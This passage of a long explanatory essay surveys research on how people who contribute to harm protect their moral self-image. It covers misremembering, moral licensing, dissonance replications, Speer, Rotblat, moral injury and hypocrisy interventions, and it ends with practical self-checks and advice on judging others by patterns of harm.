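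Carlson and colleagues also had a new group copy the transfers that earlier participants had chosen, and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. Among those whose transfers fell short of their own standard, the 138 who felt no responsibility remembered the amounts without bias, while the 79 who felt responsible anyway remembered being more generous than they had been. This fits the idea that people misremember to protect their moral self-image. But the researchers accept that those who felt responsible may have differed from the rest in other ways, because the study did not assign participants to feel responsible.

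The effect was also fairly small. In the third experiment, where even a slight mistake reduced the payment, 79 of the 143 people who had fallen short of their own standard made no mistake. About two thirds of the other 64 erred in their own favour. Some of these may have remembered correctly and given a more flattering answer out of embarrassment, though the experiment was anonymous and a wrong answer lost them money.

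This experiment shows that a person can forget something discreditable within minutes and be wrong about it in good faith, though it doesn't confirm the suggestion that perpetrators in South Africa had honestly forgotten the violence their victims described. If people also forget this way over years, an official who says he objected to most of what his ministry did may believe it, and only the files could show that he is wrong.

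### Balancing the account

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. An official who has got one family off a list might feel that he has done his share and approve the rest of the list with little guilt. People similarly give themselves credit for not having done something worse, but in moral licensing they have actually done something good.

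In an early experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had people write a story about themselves using words such as "kind" and "generous", words such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral words, then asked them for a donation to charity. People offered an average of $1.07 after using the flattering words, $2.71 after the neutral words and $5.30 after the unflattering words. The results suggest that people give less when they already feel moral and more when they feel they have something to make up for, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. Three later attempts with larger samples failed to reproduce the result.

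Meta-analyses at first suggested that moral licensing was real. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is modest and about as large as many effects in social psychology.

An average like this is too high if researchers leave their failures unpublished. A small study only gives a statistically significant result when the effect it finds is large, so if journals mostly print significant results, the effects in the small studies they print will be too large. Researchers can correct for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision and estimating what a perfectly precise study would have found. They can also estimate how likely a non-significant result is to go unpublished, and adjust the average to account for it.

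Kuper and Bott (2019) used both methods in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* The first gave an effect of -0.05, which is practically zero, and the second gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. Neither method can recover unreported studies, so the true effect is uncertain, but it is probably well below 0.31.

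*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a later meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues, combined 111 experiments with about 21,000 participants. The tendency to behave worse after a good deed had an effect size of 0.61 when somebody else could see the good deed and only 0.14 when nobody could. If people behaved worse because they felt they had earned the right to, private good deeds should count too. People may instead behave worse after a public good deed because they expect others to think well of them already.

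Some evidence comes from *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), for which Hofmann and colleagues messaged 1,252 adults several times a day for three days to ask about moral and immoral acts. People who had done something good earlier in the day were slightly more likely than usual to report doing something bad later. But this was a correlation in what people chose to report, and someone who reported a bad deed may just have been thinking hard about morality that day.

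So licensing is unlikely to explain how people live in private with having contributed to serious harm, though it may better explain why a company sponsors a children's hospital.

### The essay nobody wanted to write

Much of this research is based on the theory of cognitive dissonance, as were the early experiments on belittling victims. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs, and may change those beliefs to ease the discomfort. If this is right, a contributor who starts out disliking his work could end up believing in it.

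The standard test is to have people argue for something they oppose. For example, a student who is against higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. Researchers tell some students that they can choose whether to write it, and instruct others to write it. In theory, those who think they chose freely should do more to relieve their discomfort, by deciding that higher fees might not be so bad.

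In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind in an experiment about a campus alcohol ban, with 30 students divided equally into three groups. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment based on theirs, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In the larger experiment, students who had a free choice changed their minds no more than students who had received an instruction.

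Critics replied that the second group had still felt fairly free. On average, these students rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms repeatedly tell participants that they can leave. If they felt fairly free, they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the equivalent group and still claimed to support the theory. That is a fair point about how researchers treated those studies, but it doesn't show that the students in the new one felt forced.

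Sleegers and colleagues are more convincing about the older evidence. They list about a hundred earlier studies that used this method. None was preregistered. Most had fewer than 25 people per group, and the largest groups had only about 70. Studies that small could easily have produced impressive effects by chance, particularly if those without such effects went unpublished.

Vaidis and colleagues found that students who had argued against their own view became less opposed to the other side than students who had written about something neutral, whether or not they had chosen to argue against it. Dissonance could still explain this, but a simpler explanation is that people find their own arguments persuasive, since students who try to think of reasons for higher fees are likely to come up with a decent one.

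The researchers say they did not set out to disprove the theory and have not done so, since other kinds of evidence support it. But their result weakens the claim that free choice is what makes people change their beliefs, and it also weakens the 1960s experiments that relied on the same idea. The remaining effect may matter more for people who contribute to harm. A press officer whose boss tells her to defend a policy might come to agree with it just by doing her job, whether or not she ever felt guilty.

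### From a dollar to a deportation

Most of these experiments involve a dollar, a die or a short essay. People can easily forgive themselves for keeping a dollar, so the experiments may understate what people do to protect their self-image after causing serious harm. They may also overstate it, because small offences are easier to overlook. Carlson and colleagues point out that emotional events tend to be memorable, and that someone who has physically hurt another person may remember it for years. Some outcomes, such as a death, are also hard to misremember.

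How well the experiments apply probably depends on what the contributor does. A man who shoots people cannot avoid knowing that he harms them. Approving invoices for a camp is much more like the experiments, because each invoice is a small matter and the person approving it can avoid asking what it is for. Unlike the participants, he also has colleagues who don't ask, and his organisation may keep the information from him.

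Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used concentration camp prisoners as forced labour. His memoirs give an unusually clear description of wilful ignorance. He wrote that a friend had warned him in 1944 never to visit a certain camp in Upper Silesia, and that he had asked nobody about it because "I did not want to know what was happening there."

Speer's account may not be true. On 6 October 1943, two days after his speech to the SS officers, Himmler told a meeting of Nazi Party leaders in the same city that the Jews were being exterminated. Speer had spoken at that meeting, but insisted for years that he had left before Himmler's speech. In a private letter of 1971, made public in 2007, he wrote that he had been present when Himmler spoke. If he was, he already knew about the killing when his friend warned him, and he may have confessed to not asking because that was less shameful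 than having known.

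## Can people recognise their own part in harm?

Some people who have taken part in violence do think they did wrong, and the thought stays with them for years. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after acting against one's own values. Researchers have studied it mostly in soldiers, but they often use the term for victims of betrayal too. *Moral injury, perceived burdensomeness, thwarted belongingness, and suicidal ideation* (O’Brien, Coppin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as psychological harm resulting from "acts of wrongdoing or betrayals".

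*The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study*, a review of research on American veterans, reports that 10.8% of combat veterans had done something themselves that could cause moral injury. Other kinds of event that could cause it were more common, affecting up to 25.5%. Veterans who reported such acts of their own were more likely to have a mental disorder and to think about suicide, even after the researchers took account of how much combat they had seen. *Treatment for Moral Injury* describes a similar pattern for soldiers who had killed. The adjustment for combat matters because soldiers who kill have usually been in more danger, which can cause lasting distress by itself.

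*Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (2025) covers 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders, 6.0% of whom probably had a moral injury. This group's odds of ever having attempted suicide were 6.2 times those of the other participants, after adjustment for other mental health problems. The estimate is imprecise because the group had only about 74 people, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4. Some of the attempts may also have happened before the injury.

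Shame seems to partly explain why veterans' own wrongdoing is linked to suicidal thoughts. Levi-Belz, Zerach and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Injury and Suicide Ideation Among Combat Veterans*, surveyed 336 Israeli veterans and found that shame statistically accounted for the link. They surveyed each veteran only once, so it is also possible that depressed veterans judge their past more harshly.

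Guilt doesn't prove that a soldier did wrong, since people can feel terrible about an accident or a lawful killing. The surveys also miss veterans who did something dreadful but feel fine about it, because they don't see it as a transgression to report. But the surveys show that some people recognise their part in harm, and that recognising it can be dangerous for them, which gives others a reason to avoid it.

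### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, stopped contributing before the harm happened. Early in 1939 he realised that an atomic bomb might be possible, and he spent months worrying about whether to work on one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he decided to work on it so that fear of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb if he got one. He began experiments in Liverpool that year, and in early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

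By his own account, Rotblat saw almost at once that his reason for being there was weak, because the Americans needed such enormous resources that Germany could hardly be keeping up. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. This shocked Rotblat, but he later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that it was not why he left. He kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

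Joseph Rotblat recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick dossier and accused him of planning to parachute into Poland and give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the dates in it were impossible, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

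Many of Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project had, like him, joined out of fear of a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that they most often gave curiosity as their reason for staying. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peacetime. A third group agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

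Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, described the scientists' curiosity in nobler terms. In a speech after the war, quoted in a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, he told his colleagues that they had built the atomic bomb "because it was an organic necessity".

The scientists who waited for the test waited too long to withhold their help, because by then the weapon existed. The lesser-evil argument about Japan is harder to dismiss, because historians still disagree about whether the bombs shortened the war. Rotblat's departure therefore doesn't show that everyone who stayed was deceiving himself.

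Rotblat's case does show that a person can notice when his reason for contributing no longer holds, and act on that. This was probably easier for him because his reason was so narrow that a single fact could remove it. A physicist who had joined to serve his country would not have had such a clear moment to leave. Even so, Rotblat stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt.

Leaving was also easier for Rotblat than for some others, because he answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer, and Chadwick could see advantages in having him back in Liverpool. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat published 40 years later, though "no less noble".

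People often describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. That is hard to verify, because he officially left because of his wife, and someone else with moral objections could have given a similar cover story. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner as physicists who refused any involvement in the project.

Glover argued that one refusal can encourage another, but Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet about his, so his colleagues at Los Alamos thought he was going home to be nearer his wife. Even Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

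### Pointing out a double standard

In *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) tested whether people would change their minds after noticing an inconsistency in their own judgments. Reynolds (2019) describes the procedure in *Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*. White participants in Spain read about three attacks by white Europeans, including Anders Breivik's in Norway, and rated how responsible white Europeans in general and they themselves were. They then read about an Islamic State attack in France and a Muslim woman who owned a bakery, and rated how responsible she was for it.

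After the exercise, participants' blame of Muslims in general for the 2016 bombing of Brussels airport averaged 16 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 44 among people who had not done it. The difference was still significant a month later. Reynolds reports only a trend in the same direction after a year, although the paper's summary says the effects persisted.

The team's earlier paper, *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, 2018), reports a similar response among Americans. Such an exercise cut blame from 35.5 to 17.8 (0.47 standard deviations). It had less effect on support for anti-Muslim policies, which fell from 3.87 to 3.43 on a seven-point scale (0.23 standard deviations), and participants were somewhat less inclined to sign anti-Muslim petitions.

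The same paper also reports several attempts that failed. Of eight short videos intended to improve attitudes to Muslims, only one clearly reduced blame, and that result held when the researchers repeated the test. In that video, a Muslim woman pointed out the same double standard. Reminding Americans that their country had opposed taking in Jewish refugees made no measurable difference, and neither did correcting their exaggerated ideas about Muslim violence.

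This is better evidence than psychologists have for general moral reminders, like the Ten Commandments exercise that failed in 2018. But participants could have become consistent either by blaming Muslims less or by blaming their own group more. The Americans rated their own responsibility, and that of white Americans, at about 10 out of 100, and then lowered their blame of Muslims. They were probably right to, since a bank teller in Jordan has nothing to do with a bombing in Brussels. However, nobody had to accept responsibility. Someone who contributes to harm and notices that he condemns a rival for the same conduct could also become consistent by excusing them both.

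The exercise may also have changed what participants were willing to say more than what they believed. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) suggests that it made people think about whether they had the standing to blame anyone, and people who think they lack that standing tend to keep their criticism to themselves.

### Visible victims, named decisions and colleagues who refuse

An organisation might also change the situation instead of the person. Fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when the learner sat in the same room, which suggests that people are less willing to harm a victim they can see. *Preventing Religion-Based Hate Crime Victimization Among Youth*, a review, describes an experiment on attitudes in which Americans watched either *Friends* or *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom with likeable Muslim characters. Those who watched *Little Mosque on the Prairie* were less prejudiced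 for up to four weeks.

In *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying*, people judging imagined bullying dehumanised a likeable victim a little less than a mean one (by 0.31 standard deviations) and blamed him far less (by 1.02). This suggests that what people know about a victim matters, as well as whether they can see him. This could also work against victims, because an organisation can show its staff only the unpleasant ones.

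Seeing other people refuse can make someone much more likely to refuse too. In one of Milgram's versions, two other "teachers", who were working for him, refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. In Jerry Burger's shorter version in 2009, 63% of participants who saw one person refuse at 90 volts were still ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who saw nobody refuse, a difference that could easily be chance. Milgram's two rebels stopped after the learner had demanded to be let out, but Burger's stopped before that, so that refusal may have looked like a personal quirk. Both experiments lasted a single session, and someone who followed another person's example there may not do so later at work.

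*Shared responsibility in collective decisions* (Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig, 2019) argues that people like to decide in groups partly because it protects them from regret and punishment. This fits Bandura's finding that people gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, and it is a reason to put one person's name on each harmful decision. But making people answer for a decision can backfire. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more self-critically if they know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they find out only after committing themselves, they mostly look for better ways to defend what they decided. The Post Office's executives faced a public inquiry years after their decisions, when they had a great deal to defend.

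### Karen checks herself

Contributors can't always wait for their employer to arrange this. Four checks could help Karen, the saleswoman who has heard that one of her gas heaters leaks carbon monoxide.

Karen could write down in advance what would make her leave, and give a dated copy to a friend. For example, she could write that she will stop selling the heater if a second household falls ill or if the company refuses to have it tested. Otherwise, when a second household falls ill, she may decide that two is not many.

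An experiment on hiring gives this check some indirect support. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose a police chief. They tended to treat whichever qualifications the male applicant had as the important ones, but those who had committed to criteria before seeing the applicants did not favour the man. The study was small and didn't test whether anyone leaves a job. Rotblat's story also fits, though it is only one case and he never had to enforce a written rule.

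**One check is to judge the same act as if a rival had done it.** If Karen would call it disgraceful for a saleswoman at a competing company to keep selling with the same complaints in her folder, she needs to find a relevant difference between them. Bruneau and colleagues' exercise is the closest test of this check. The check is limited because Karen might excuse the rival.

Some evidence suggests that people who condemn others for what they do themselves believe in the standards they apply. Yu and Contreras-Huerta (2022) had 62 people decide whether to profit by hurting someone and then judge others who had made the same choice. Those who blamed others more showed more signs of guilt and conflict about their own decisions. Asking Karen about a rival may therefore bring out a standard she really holds.

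**She could ask someone who gains nothing from her staying.** Her manager wants the sales and her husband needs her salary, but a retired gas fitter has no stake. This check is supported mostly by argument rather than by studies. Outsiders don't always see more clearly, as the uninvolved people in Falk and colleagues' donation experiment showed. Asking also helps only if she listens. In 1939 Rotblat asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether to work on the bomb. Wertenstein would not decide for him but said he wouldn't work on it himself, and Rotblat went ahead anyway.

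**Karen can estimate how much harm would occur with and without her.** Suppose the company sells 10,000 of these heaters a year and one in 200 leaks badly enough to poison a household. That makes 50 poisoned households a year. Karen sells 400 heaters, and her replacement would sell 360. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the safety regulator would stop sales at once if she sent it the complaints.

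| What Karen does | Poisoned households in a year, on average |
|---|---|
| Keeps selling and says nothing | 50 |
| Resigns and says nothing | 49.8 |
| Sends the complaints to the regulator | 35 |

Resigning quietly would make her feel better and prevent one poisoning every five years, while reporting the complaints would prevent 15 a year. She invented the leak rate, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. If only one heater in 2,000 leaks, both figures would be ten times smaller, and reporting would still prevent 75 times as many poisonings as resigning. Resigning would prevent more only if the regulator's chance of acting were below 0.4%.

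The table leaves out her risk of losing her job, and the families who would go cold if the heater turned out to be safe. The method rests on argument. People bend such estimates to suit themselves, so she should work them out with the gas fitter. The conditions for a sound lesser-evil argument apply here too.

### When the comfortable belief is true

Karen may go through all this and conclude, as she hoped, that the heater is safe. She could still be right.

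Suppose the test results so far leave the heater equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, there is a 95% chance that Karen will conclude that it is safe. If it is dangerous, there is still an 80% chance that she will conclude that it is safe, because she wants to keep her job. Her opinion that it is safe should raise the probability that it is from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The gas fitter also passes 95% of safe heaters, but he passes only 20% of dangerous ones. His opinion that it is safe would raise the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%.

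Karen's opinion is very weak evidence because she has a stake in the answer, but her stake doesn't make the heater more likely to be dangerous. The remedy is to find better evidence rather than believe the opposite of what she says. An anxious colleague who would call almost any heater dangerous is no more informative than Karen.

Other people can exploit self-suspicion. A competitor who wants Karen to stop selling a good heater could tell her that a guilty person would feel as confident as she does. An innocent person would too, so her confidence isn't evidence of guilt. But a conscientious person is more likely to give in to the accusation than an unscrupulous one, so constant doubt could leave a company with only the staff who don't worry about harm.

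Self-suspicion can also paralyse people. A surgeon who re-examined her motives before every incision would be a worse surgeon, and research on moral injury suggests that severe guilt can be dangerous. A reasonable compromise is for people to examine their motives more carefully when the possible harm is greater, then act on what they conclude until they learn something new or reach a review date set in advance. This may not catch every self-serving belief, and people could still choose a review date that suits them.

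### Judging other people by what keeps happening

It is even harder to tell what someone else is thinking, so one proposal is to judge people less by their intentions and more by the pattern of harm around them. A group that waits for proof of malice will rarely act, because most people who exploit others have a story in which they are behaving decently. Under this proposal, a group that notices its charming treasurer has taken money from three clubs and called it borrowing would remove his access to the account without first deciding whether he is dishonest.

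A person who makes an honest mistake will usually stop once somebody explains it. If he keeps making mistakes that benefit him even after the explanation, his good intentions do not protect the people he harms.

Patterns can also mislead. A surgeon who takes the most difficult cases will lose more patients than a colleague who avoids them, and an unpopular person may attract more complaints for the same behaviour. The Post Office saw repeated shortfalls at its branches and treated the subpostmasters as thieves, when faulty software had produced the pattern. Many of them said they had done nothing wrong, but thieves would have said the same, so their denials could not show that they were innocent.

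The unfairness is greater when the consequence is punishment. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind because people think it matters whether someone meant to do wrong or was reckless. It seems fairer to use a pattern only to decide whether to investigate someone or temporarily limit what he can do, and to ask about intent before punishing him. Even a temporary limit can ruin an innocent person's reputation, so whoever imposes it should first look for another cause of the pattern. In the Post Office's case, that would have meant asking why so many people with no history of theft had apparently started stealing after the same computer system arrived.
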